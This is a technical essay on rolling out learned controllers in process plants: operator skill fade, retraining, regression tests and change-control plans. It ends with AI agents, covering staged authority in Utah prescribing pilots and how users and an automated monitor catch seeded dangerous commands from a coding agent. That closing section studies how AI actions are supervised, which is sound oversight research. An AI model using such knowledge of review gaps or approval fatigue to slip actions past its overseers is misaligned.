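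A controller that works well can also hide the signs of a fault. Suppose a slow fault would cool the example column by a further 0.1 °C every hour. The learned controller compensates by raising the steam flow by 0.05 t/h every hour, so the temperature trend stays flat. With a clamp of 0.5 t/h, the temperature starts to fall after 10 hours, when the steam flow reaches its upper bound. With a clamp of 2 t/h, the temperature doesn't start to fall until 40 hours have passed, when the controller is masking a disturbance of 4 °C.

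A PI controller would hide the fault in the same way. Bainbridge's remedy is to have the automatic system also watch for unusual movement. An alarm that sounds when the steam flow is 0.3 t/h above normal for no known reason would go off after six hours with either clamp.

### Knowledge of the plant's current state

According to Bainbridge, operators of manual plants sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, because they needed more than the current readings. An operator who raised the steam ten minutes ago knows that most of the warming is still to come, but one who has only been watching has to work this out from the trends.

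That takes time, and the process may drift too far in the meantime. Suppose the learned controller fails just as colder feed arrives, and the fallback holds the last steam setpoint. The colder feed would eventually cool the column by 3 °C. If it acts with the same 20-minute time constant as the steam, the column is 1.6 °C too cold after 15 minutes and 2.3 °C after 30.

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether people handle failures worse after working with more automation. More automation correlated with better routine performance (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but also with worse performance when people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34) and with weaker awareness of the situation (−0.29). Results varied a good deal between experiments, and two of the eleven that measured awareness found that it improved with more automation.

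Performance after a failure dropped most when the automation went from analyzing information to choosing the action. In that group of experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, but this figure appears to rest on only two experiments, including Manzey and colleagues' test with a simulated life-support system. If the same holds in plants, the loss starts in advisory mode, before the loop is closed, because the controller is already choosing the moves.

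Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis selected its experiments reasonably, but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. Most of the experiments used students. A refinery operator with twenty years' experience may lose awareness of the process more slowly, or may have much more to monitor.

Recent experiments with AI in simulated control rooms have produced conflicting findings about operators' awareness. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave participants AI advice while they ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, plus some irrelevant ones. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control of a tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. The advice improved performance and reduced workload, but the researchers warn that awareness may fall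 as operators come to depend on it.

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) describe a study by the same research group with a formaldehyde simulator and 47 participants. They found lower perceived workload and *higher* awareness. The 2025 journal article by Amazu, Baldissone and colleagues is a later version of this work, so it is not a separate confirmation. The two results may differ because the researchers compared different groups or measured awareness differently. Both experiments tested advice in short simulated scenarios, so they do not show what happens to operators after a year of closed-loop control.

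### Fading manual skill

Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Without practice, the sense of how far to adjust a control and how long to wait fades first, so a formerly experienced operator may behave like a beginner.

Suppose the temperature in the example column is 1 °C too low. The right response is to add 0.5 t/h of steam and then wait a long time. An operator who has lost the sense of how slowly the column responds checks after 15 minutes, sees that it has warmed by only 0.4 °C, and adds another 0.3 t/h. The column ends up 0.6 °C too warm. The operator may then wonder whether the steam valve is faulty, which makes it harder to diagnose whatever caused the takeover.

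Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, measured how quickly people forget such a procedure. They trained 240 engineering students for two hours to start up a simulated wastewater plant, 80 in each of three studies. One study used a fixed sequence of 13 steps, another added a branch that depended on a temperature, and the third had two sequences running in parallel. A week later, three-quarters of the students had a refresher of about 30 minutes. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help. The table shows the average output in liters of purified gas.

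| Group and time | Fixed sequence | Sequence with a branch | Parallel sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refresher, after training | 337 | 396 | 490 |
| No refresher, week 3 | 83 | 19 | 44 |
| Practice refresher, week 3 | 207 | 106 | 294 |
| Test refresher, week 3 | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Written exercises, week 3 | 113 | 1 | 157 |

Among students who had no refresher, output had fallen by 75 to 95 percent by week 3. Part of that drop comes from the method, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best of four runs after training with their first run in week 3. The students were also beginners who had known the task for only a couple of hours. The figures show that people can forget an unused start-up procedure within weeks, but not how fast an experienced operator would forget it.

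Overall, practice protected best against mistakes. But the practice group ran the start-up four times with the manual at hand, while the test group ran it once, so some of the advantage may come from repetition alone. In the study where the procedure branched, the difference in output between students who had a refresher and those who had none was not statistically significant. The written exercises had almost no effect in that study, perhaps because the students had practiced the steps on paper but not choosing between them.

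Outside process control, [*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*] reviews similar but disputed evidence.

The 2026 review reports that automation left pilots' motor skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures. It also reports that 19 endoscopists detected fewer growths without AI after using it routinely, with their detection rate falling from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, although the patients before and after also differed.

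### What operators do with a controller they do not understand

Operators also lose practice with the learned controller itself if they rarely have to think about what it is doing. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, describes two opposite reactions to MPC moves that operators do not understand. Some operators switch the controller off each time, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others leave everything to it and blame it for every problem.

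Operators can mistake a controller's correct move for an error. In an example from Forbes and colleagues, a controller adjusts two steam pressures to hold two moisture readings at their targets. When one pressure reaches its limit, the controller lets the first moisture reading fall below target because this brings the second closer to its target. An operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted.

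Narrowing a controller's limits is less visible than switching it off. In *Switching off*, Boder recalls a large optimizer on a refinery's catalytic cracker that operators had left off for quite a while. Over time they had narrowed the limits on most of its flows, temperatures and pressures, until the optimizer had nothing left to adjust. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the industry, calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* also reports that it is not uncommon to find controllers disabled or their limits narrowed.

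Operators sometimes have to work around a controller while it is still running. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003), which drew on more than a week of formal observation at over five refineries, describes a blower fault that halved the air supply to a cracker. The temperature fell, and the temperature loop would normally have responded by adding hot catalyst, which in this case would have cooled the unit further. The plant's procedure told operators to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint so that the loop would not add catalyst. To do this, they had to know how the loop would react as well as how the plant worked. A neural network's reaction would be much harder to predict, so switching the network off is probably safer.

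Better displays are one remedy. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analyzed how operators worked with MPC and found that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not support monitoring, diagnosis or control well. They designed a display to make the controller's behavior easier to follow. In *Model Predictive Control*, McMillan recommends displays that show how much each controlled variable and disturbance contributes to a controller move.

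For the example column, such a display might attribute 0.2 t/h of a 0.3 t/h increase to the low temperature and 0.1 t/h to colder feed. A reinforcement learning policy does not produce this breakdown, but engineers can estimate it by setting one input at a time to its normal value and recalculating the move. The estimates will not always add up to the total move, because a neural network can respond to a combination of inputs.

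Training is the other remedy. Boder advises engineers to keep a list of every shift and every operator, because someone returning from a long break or covering from another job may never have seen the controller. He recommends teaching people at the panel, supplemented by a classroom day on a simulator. Engineers should also ask shift operators early in the design how they run the unit by hand, which limits they watch, and what they do when they reach one.

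According to Boder, most plants let operators change limits freely, while a few allow changes only to essential limits, which prevents pinching but may hold back good operators. For a newly closed loop, a sensible compromise is to let operators tighten any limit but have the tighter value expire at the end of the shift, so the next crew has to renew it deliberately to keep it. This is in line with Darby's advice in *Model Predictive Control* that limits should be consistent across shifts.

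### Keeping operators in practice

Bainbridge suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. On the example column, a steam move takes 105 minutes to have its full effect, so an operator who took over for half an hour would make several moves and hand the column back before finding out whether they were right. Operators would learn more from a four-hour session once a quarter. The interlocks stay active during the session, and the crew can choose a calm day at first and a less convenient one later.

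If operators ran the process by hand before the learned controller was introduced, the hours when they still do so can also serve as a baseline in an on-off trial. During those baseline hours, operators should not simply copy the controller's last settings.

Simulators let operators practice handling situations that nobody should create on a real plant. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator is enough to teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. A team that trained its controller in a simulator can use the same one to train operators, but if that simulator has the wrong dead time, operators will learn the same mistake as the controller. Nobody can simulate unknown faults, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

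Short refreshers may be enough to slow the loss of manual skill. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues reviewed research on high-risk industries and found that little is known about which refreshers work in highly automated settings. In a summary of the review, Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reports that even watching a video can help, and that less experienced staff gain more from practical exercises. *What should I do now?* (2025) tested two short formats in the chemical industry. 24 trainee technicians practiced emergency tasks in virtual reality, and 45 people practiced teamwork on the job. Both formats showed potential, but the samples were small. According to the study, the chemical industry has no standard for refreshers comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

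Handback practice should test whether operators understand the state of the process as well as whether they can carry out the steps. Before taking any action, the operator could say where the temperature is heading, which limits are active and how the last few steam changes will still affect it. If most operators cannot answer, the plant needs a better handback display or an automatic fallback that gives them more time.

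Operators also need to be told what they did wrong in a drill, or the drill is of little use. Krebsbach and Musliner discussed operators' mistakes with a trainer who had recorded them but would not raise them with the operators for fear of giving offence.

Each shift needs enough operators to handle an incident. Krebsbach and Musliner report that a minor refinery incident can require anything from one action to hundreds over several hours. A plant that cuts its crew because most shifts are quiet under closed-loop control may be short of people when the controller switches off. A reasonable rule is that every shift includes someone who has recently run the unit by hand. Supervisors should practice as well, since they can't give an operator much help if they are equally out of practice.

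### Whether steady running makes up for lost skill

Defenders of closed-loop control can reply that fewer upsets and lower workload matter more than skills the plant rarely needs. The Yokkaichi controller has run for more than four years without reported model-related problems. According to McMillan and Weiner's series, MPC also keeps plants running longer because it predicts violations and moves the process away from limits in time. But Krebsbach and Musliner observed that advanced control pushes a plant close to its limits for profit, so operators who switch it off in an upset start with little room for error. Both accounts can be true if upsets become rarer but harder to handle.

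In purely financial terms, the reply is often right. Suppose the learned controller saves 0.5 t/h of steam compared with manual operation, at 30 euros a tonne, or about 131,000 euros a year. Suppose a difficult takeover happens every two years and costs 30,000 euros with an unpracticed operator but 5,000 with a practiced one. The loss of skill then costs 12,500 euros a year, less than a tenth of the saving.

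The plant can use the controller and still keep its operators in practice. If ten operators each run the column by hand for four hours a quarter, the controller is off for 160 hours a year and the plant loses 2,400 euros in steam savings. The practice pays for itself if it prevents about a fifth of the extra loss. This calculation leaves out injuries, which the interlocks have to prevent whether or not the operator is in practice.

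Lower workload is also only a partial argument for closed-loop control. It helps operators who would otherwise be overloaded, but those with almost nothing to do can stop paying attention. Some of the work also changes form. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* cites 2000 research by Jamieson and Guerlain to argue that understanding MPC takes up some of an operator's mental capacity.

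Some vendors even promote AI as a way for less experienced people to run a plant. Some evidence supports this while the AI is working. Abbas and colleagues consider their system particularly useful for junior operators in training, and cite an experiment in which 32 graduate students made 25 percent fewer errors with a decision aid for nuclear plants. The experiment does not show how well the students would manage if the aid failed.

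Experience at existing plants cannot yet show whether closed-loop control erodes manual skill, because the people supervising the controllers often used to do the work themselves. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on skills that later generations of operators would not have. If a tenth of the operators leave each year, about two-thirds of those who once ran the process by hand are still there after four years, but only about a third after ten. Before a plant relies on less experienced crews, it should have its newest operators handle a realistic upset on the simulator with the learned controller switched off.

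## Retraining a controller that already has authority

Plants update learned controllers when the process, the sensors or the goals change, and some retrain them on a schedule. After an update, the controller may behave differently from what operators are used to. Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier stages, because the clean days and the on-off trial came from a version that no longer runs.

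### Why plants update a controller

Some changes build up slowly and then reverse suddenly. In the chiller project, Luo and colleagues describe heat exchangers that lose performance over months to years as scale, biofilm and dirt collect on their surfaces. Cleaning restores their performance immediately. Sensors also drift, then jump back when recalibrated. A new feedstock can also force a controller update, as on the cracker in Buenemann's case study.

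A plant's goals can also change. If the price of steam doubles, the plant may accept a slightly less pure product to save steam. A controller that uses a process model to search for its moves can use the new price at once, but a reinforcement learning policy learned its moves under the old price, so the team usually has to retrain it.

An update that works well now can make the control loop unstable when the plant's condition changes. Suppose fouling lowers the response of the example column from 2 to 1.7 °C per t/h of steam. A learned controller with a gain of 2 now corrects less of each disturbance, so the team retrains it. The new gain of 2.4 restores the old accuracy, and swings on the fouled column halve about every 67 minutes. When a maintenance crew later cleans the heat exchanger, the response returns to 2 °C per t/h. The highest stable gain is then 2.26, so swings double about every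 two hours. The old gain of 2 would have been stable. The team should therefore review the controller after every cleaning, even if nobody has changed the software.

### What each kind of update leaves valid

| Update | What changes | Old evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed limit | The clamp, move limit or operating envelope | The record for moves and conditions that both the old and new limits allow |
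| Refitted model | The process model; the optimizer and constraints stay | Tests of the limiter, watchdog and fallback; the operating record only where the new model leads to nearly the same moves |
| Retrained policy | The weights; inputs and outputs stay | Tests of the limiter, watchdog and fallback; the operating record mainly as a baseline |
| New architecture | The inputs, structure or computing time | Tests of the limiter and prior control; tests of timing and data handling start again |
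| Continuous online learning | The weights, while the controller is in charge | The record of the learning procedure as a whole, since no version lasts long |

Narrowing a limit is usually the safest change, but the new limit can conflict with another constraint and leave the controller no permitted move. A refitted model is easier to check than a retrained policy because engineers can compare its predictions with measurements.

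### Small updates that change many decisions

A small update to a controller can change its behavior substantially. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied reinforcement learning agents that play Atari games by estimating the value of each possible action and choosing the one with the highest estimate. In a typical run, a single update to the network's weights changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of all game states. One of the agents made each update from only 32 recorded moves.

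When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many adjustments it would take to change 10 percent of the decisions, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, each adjustment still changed about 5 percent of decisions even though scores had stopped improving, which means that much of the churn was unrelated to getting better at the game. The churn dropped sharply when the researchers let only a linear part of the network keep learning.

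Retraining a plant controller takes far more than one gradient update. A month of five-minute data has about 8,600 rows, so a single pass in batches of 32 makes about 270 updates. Many of the changes will cancel out. A steam setpoint can also shift by just 0.01 t/h, whereas an Atari agent must switch between separate actions. The chiller controller is closer to the Atari case because it picks the best-scoring combination from a long list, so a slight change in predicted energy can make it run one pump fewer.

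Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, extended the idea to policies with continuous outputs. They measured churn as the average change in output on a reference set of states that the update did not train on. They found that over successive updates, changes in the value estimates lead to further changes in the policy, and vice versa. Adding a penalty for changing the outputs on a separate batch of data reduced churn and improved learning in their experiments.

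Churn is useful during training because it makes the agent try different actions. Schaul and colleagues found that performance often collapsed when they removed both churn and deliberate random moves. A plant can allow churn in the simulator and still run a frozen copy of the controller on the column.

### New models that fail where old ones succeeded

In image recognition, a negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both classified 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4 percent. Replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5 percent of the images and correct about as many errors. Even replacing a much weaker network with a far better one caused negative flips on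 3 percent.

Adding data does not prevent negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of them when a model is retrained on the old and new data together. A plant does something similar when it retrains a controller every month. *MUSCLE* (2024), a study of language models, found more negative flips when the update brought a smaller gain. A routine retraining expected to cut steam use by half a percent may therefore not be worth the risk of new errors.

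Larger and newer models have the same problem. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined five updates within families of language models, all of which raised average accuracy. On one programming benchmark, each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved. No single warning sign predicted the failures across tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. This lost some answers that the new model had got right, so only one of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

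Training methods can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues penalized the new network for departing from the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. This cut the negative flip rate from 6.4 to 2.4 percent with almost no change in overall error. Averaging several networks lowered it further, but according to *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023), averaging mainly removes flips due to randomness in training, not those due to a changed design or different data. The ten networks in the chiller controller would presumably have the same limitation.

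For a plant, the equivalent of a negative flip is an upset that the old controller handled and the new one does not. Suppose the old controller handles 180 of 200 simulated upsets and the new one handles 186. The new one may have fixed six cases and broken none, or fixed 16 and broken ten. The team should count the broken cases separately and find out what they have in common. Even if none of the 180 breaks, the new controller could still fail in up to about one in 60 similar upsets that the old one handled.

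### Comparing two versions on the same log

Engineers can also feed both versions the same N logged states and average the difference between their outputs, as in Tang and Berseth's definition:

D = (1/N) Σ |u_new(s) − u_old(s)|

Calculating where the retrained controller differs from the current one takes minutes. The largest differences, sorted by feed rate and season, matter more than the average difference, because the average mostly reflects hours when the plant is running steadily.

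This comparison can miss the same problems as shadow mode. If the logged temperatures stay within 0.1 °C of normal, the controllers with gains of 2 and 2.4 never differ by more than 0.04 t/h, even though only one of them is stable on the cleaned column. The log is somewhat more useful than one from a first shadow run, because a learned controller created the conditions in it and its successor may stay close to them. But the new version still had no influence on the process while the log was recorded.

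A more demanding approach keeps the existing controller unchanged and adds to it. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation*, argue that ordinary retraining changes every response slightly and leaves no record of the changes, so the team has to repeat every later test. Their method searches for a disturbance that the existing controller cannot handle, trains a short corrective skill for it, and learns a rule for when to activate the skill. The rule must keep the skill inactive in every state from a stored set of successful runs. The addition goes into service only if the combined controller recovers from the new disturbance and reproduces all the stored runs exactly.

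After two rounds of additions, simulated humanoid robots following set motions, such as a dance and a lunge, recovered from 62 more of 192 test disturbances, and they still recovered in every case that the original controller had handled. However, this guarantee limited the gains. Without the rule about stored runs, the controller recovered in 33 further cases but no longer recovered in 11 others, and eight of the protected runs failed. In two repeat experiments, the method stalled after the first addition because it could not target failures that its own additions had caused.

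Exact replay needs a simulator that gives the same result every time, because a real column never does. A plant could use the method in its simulator and then check the additions on the column like any other update. Storing runs is a good idea even if the plant doesn't use the method, and every upset that caused trouble should become a permanent test.

### The chiller project's release test

Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on data through the latest day. They could not compare each new model with the last one on the live plant, because a fair comparison would have needed weeks of similar weather. They relied instead on their sensitivity tests, because early models had predicted well while ignoring the controller's actions.

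To set the expected responses, the engineers checked each of their few dozen relations against plant records in which other conditions were roughly constant. For example, when the outdoor wet-bulb temperature (which reflects humidity as well as heat) was between 55 and 60°F, two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons of cooling, but less at 800 tons.

Software then generated so many tests from these relations, each changing one action in a recorded state, that nobody could review them one by one. The team therefore combined them into a score:

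score = average over relations of ( average over states of |predicted change − expected change| / n )

The number n puts the relations on a common scale, so that a relation in kilowatts does not outweigh one in degrees. For most relations, n was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy use, the engineers chose n by hand, because the weather caused most of the variation. A lower score is better. The team decided on new releases mainly by this score and also used it to choose between network designs.

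The test is cheap and catches a fault that prediction error misses. Its weakness is the averaging. Suppose a model of the example column has 30 relations. Model A is off by 0.15 on every one, so it scores 0.15. Model B is off by 0.05 on 29 of them but predicts that steam cools the column by 2 °C per t/h instead of warming it by 2. If n is 2 °C, that relation has an error of 2, and the model scores

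(29 × 0.05 + 2) / 30 = 0.115

Model B scores better but would drive the column the wrong way. A plant that adopts the test should also reject any model that gets the sign of an important relation wrong, whatever its average score.

Changing one action at a time also misses errors that appear only when two actions change together. The expected responses come from past data, so they need updating after a cleaning or an equipment change. Otherwise, the test favors a model that matches how the plant used to behave.

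Luo and colleagues do not report whether every daily model had to pass or only new designs did. Each version was in control for at most a day before the next one replaced it. The learned controller ran for about 45 days at each site, so even with a perfect record, the true rate of bad versions could be as high as about one in 15. The record is evidence about the retraining procedure, but it is only weak evidence about any single model.

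### Going back into service

A plant can avoid repeating the whole rollout after each update by sending the new version back a few steps. One procedure for the example column is:

1. **Freeze both versions.** The stored package includes the weights, the list of inputs, their units and scaling, the limits and the dates of the training data. Somebody who restores only the weights may run an old network on inputs with a new scale.
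2. **Run regression tests.** These include the release test, the stored upsets, and simulations of both the clean and the fouled column.
3. **Run the new version in shadow mode for a few days** while the old one controls the column. This tests the timing and the data connection, and reviewers examine the largest differences.
4. **Tighten the limits.** The new version starts with the clamp at 0.5 t/h, even if the old one had earned 2 t/h.
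5. **Hold a trial of fixed length.** If the old version is still safe to run, the two can alternate by day, which gives a direct comparison.
6. **Keep the previous version ready.** If the new one misbehaves, the PI controller takes over first, and an engineer then decides whether to restore the old version.

The last step, going back to the old version, should not be automatic, because that version may no longer suit the process. If the team retrained the controller for a new feedstock, the old version was never trained on it. Prior control is then better until somebody has found the fault.

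The trial also limits how often a plant should retrain. If each new version spends two weeks under tight limits, monthly updates keep the column restricted for almost half the year. Quarterly updates reduce that to about 15 percent of the year and give each version about 90 days to build its own record.

### A recalibrated sensor and a new policy

Suppose the column's temperature sensor has drifted until it reads 0.5 °C too low, so the learned controller has been keeping the column 0.5 °C too warm. When a technician recalibrates the sensor, the reading jumps by 0.5 °C, and the column now needs 0.25 t/h less steam to hold its target. The controller's weights are unchanged, but it receives a new combination of temperature and steam. In a second case, the sensor is accurate, but the team installs a policy trained with a different reward.

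| Stage | Recalibrated sensor | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Replay stored upsets with the reading shifted by 0.5 °C | Repeat in full |
| Shadow mode | One day, to check the data and the direction of the moves | One to two weeks |
| Advisory mode | Skip | A few shifts, so that operators see the new habits |
| Operator-approved mode | Skip | Skip if the write connection is unchanged |
| Closed loop within tight limits | Two or three days | Repeat in full, with a new count of clean days |
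| Closed loop within wider limits | Return to the old limits | Widen in steps, as the first time |
| Fallback drills | One, because the PI controller uses the same sensor | One for each trigger that depends on the policy's software |

The steam should stay at a fixed setpoint while the technician recalibrates the sensor, so that neither controller reacts to false readings. The team also has to record the recalibration date in the data archive. Otherwise, a later retraining would mix readings from before and after that date, and the model would learn that the same temperature needs two different steam flows. If the drift was gradual, nobody can correct the older readings exactly, and it may be better to drop the data from the last months before the recalibration.

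### Preauthorized change plans in medicine

Medical regulators have faced the same problem, because a device maker may need a new approval each time it improves an AI model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a maker submit a plan for future changes along with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the modifications, explain how the maker will develop, validate and install them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker does not need a new submission for each modification in it.

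According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the maker must carry out each change exactly as the plan prescribes, and any change outside the plan still needs a new submission. Plans may cover automatic or manual updates, for all devices or for a single site. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA advises including only a limited number of modifications. The approach is spreading, and RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for agencies that want to adopt it.

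A process plant could write a similar plan as part of its management of change. For the example column, it might read:

- **Modifications:** The team may refit the model every quarter with the same inputs, network and reward.
- **Method:** The new model must pass the release test with no wrong signs, break none of the stored upsets, and run for two weeks with a clamp of 0.5 t/h.
- **Impact:** The worst result of a bad refit is a temperature error of 1 °C from the steam, which can spoil product but does not approach the pressure trip.

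A wider clamp, a new input or a new reward would fall outside the plan and need its own review. Such a plan would save paperwork and, more usefully, make the team set its criteria before it has a new model it wants to install. But a device maker has to convince an outside regulator, whereas a plant would mostly be approving its own plan. It is unclear whether US inspectors would accept one approval for a series of refits under the process-safety rule.

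### Frozen controllers and controllers that keep learning

A frozen controller builds up a record, and engineers can reproduce its past actions, but it does not adapt as the plant changes. A controller that keeps learning can follow fouling and feed changes without waiting for the next release, which is why Luo and colleagues retrained theirs daily. Their savings grew during the trial, but they suggest this could be due to more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather, so the trend does not show that daily retraining was worthwhile.

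Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a standard policy for keeping an aerial robot hovering in wind collapsed after 10 million training steps, while two modified training methods kept working. A column that produces one step every 5 minutes would take 95 years to generate that much data, but a team that keeps training the same network in a simulator can reach 10 million steps quickly. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that noise can speed up the loss on harder control tasks, though it can help on easier ones. Resetting parts of the network was one of the remedies that helped, but a plant would have to treat the reset controller as a new policy.

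*Episodically adapted network-based controllers* (2025) reports that for linear problems, updating a stabilizing policy with enough data produces another stabilizing policy. The data must also vary enough to distinguish the effects of the controller's moves from everything else, and closed-loop records often lack that variation. Neural policies on nonlinear plants have no comparable guarantee.

For most plants, frozen versions with scheduled releases are the better choice. Fouling takes months, so a quarterly refit can keep up with it, and daily learning would give up most of the operating record for little benefit. Faster learning makes sense if the plant limits it to a few numbers with fixed bounds. Suppose the column's response always stays between 1.7 and 2.3 °C per t/h, and the controller may adjust its gain only between 1.3 and 1.8. The loop is stable if 0.221 × response × gain is below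 1, and the worst combination gives 0.221 × 2.3 × 1.8 = 0.91. Engineers can therefore check the whole range before learning starts, provided the gain changes slowly, for example once a day.

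## What carries over to general AI agents

General AI agents write code, operate computers and make decisions for organizations. Most rely on a language model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. Some already receive authority in steps. Staged rollout as practiced in process plants suits an agent that makes one kind of decision many times, such as renewing prescriptions, much better than one that can do almost anything on a computer.

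The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can require even a capable agent to consult its user before each action. Plant engineers also decide a controller's authority separately from its capability. The levels include no shadow mode, and a developer must still decide what evidence justifies moving an agent from one level to the next.

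### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can relax its rules for an AI company for a limited time, and it has used this power to let AI prescribe drugs in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports on Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages:

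- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
- In the third stage, a physician reviews a sample every week.

The first stage corresponds to operator-approved mode, and the other two to closed-loop control. Reviewing a prescription afterwards produces evidence about the AI's performance but may come too late to protect the patient. The main protection is then the restriction on treatments, which works like a clamp on a controller's output. The AI can select only preapproved topical treatments for adults, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

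If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients, the rule of three excludes error rates above about 3 percent. After 500 patients without an error, it excludes rates above about 0.6 percent. These figures cover only errors that the physicians notice, so if they notice half of all errors, finding none in the first 100 patients excludes only rates above about 6 percent. Rare cases may also not come up during the test. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease that the AI mistakes for acne, there is a 60 percent chance that no such patient appears among the first 500.

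The first stage is unlikely to be free of errors if every disagreement counts as one. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the AI's recommendations. If the agreement rate were exactly 96 percent, there would be roughly four disagreements in the first 100 patients, a result consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 9 percent. Doctors also disagree with each other, so the company and the state need to define an error before they start counting.

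In another Utah pilot, Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of the first 250 renewals before the AI can proceed, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. They review the next 1,000 renewals after they are made. The pass mark allows at most four disagreements, and an AI with a true disagreement rate of 3 percent would still have about a 13 percent chance of passing. But it is a clearer criterion than ENEOS Materials or Google has published for its learned controller. The pilot also has an operating envelope. Patients must be stable, and cases with signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy go to a clinician.

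Much of the early evidence comes from the companies, as it does in process plants. In an older pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians in the first five months, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah has started an independent review.

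Utah has more control over changes than most plants' regulators do. Its agreement with the company Nolla lets Nolla do only what its proposal describes, and only for 12 months (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). All parties must sign any amendment.

The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of ladder, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". A draft law that Utah published on November 24 partly supports this objection. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft counts a review as meaningful only if a clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient. Checks of a sample, checks afterwards and checks by a clinician with too little time do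 not count. By that definition, nobody meaningfully reviews Nolla's prescriptions after the first stage, and the AI could work that way only under a special agreement with the state. The draft would also make hospitals record which version of each AI tool is running, which they need in order to match a clean record to the right version.

### How users supervise a coding agent

The AI company Anthropic has published detailed data on how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 percent. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, so they seem to examine plans more closely than single commands, though some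 may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds about the task.

A high approval rate could mean that most requests were safe, so Anthropic tested reviewers with seeded errors, as a plant can test its operators. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, much as approval can become routine in a control room. An automated check called auto mode, which uses a language model to judge each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

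The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Its data from real use are consistent with that result. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent under auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

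If Utah's physicians caught errors only as often as these testers did, a first stage with no errors found would rule out only error rates above about 22 percent. Physicians probably catch a much larger share, and the companies could measure that share by planting a few wrong prescriptions among those awaiting approval.

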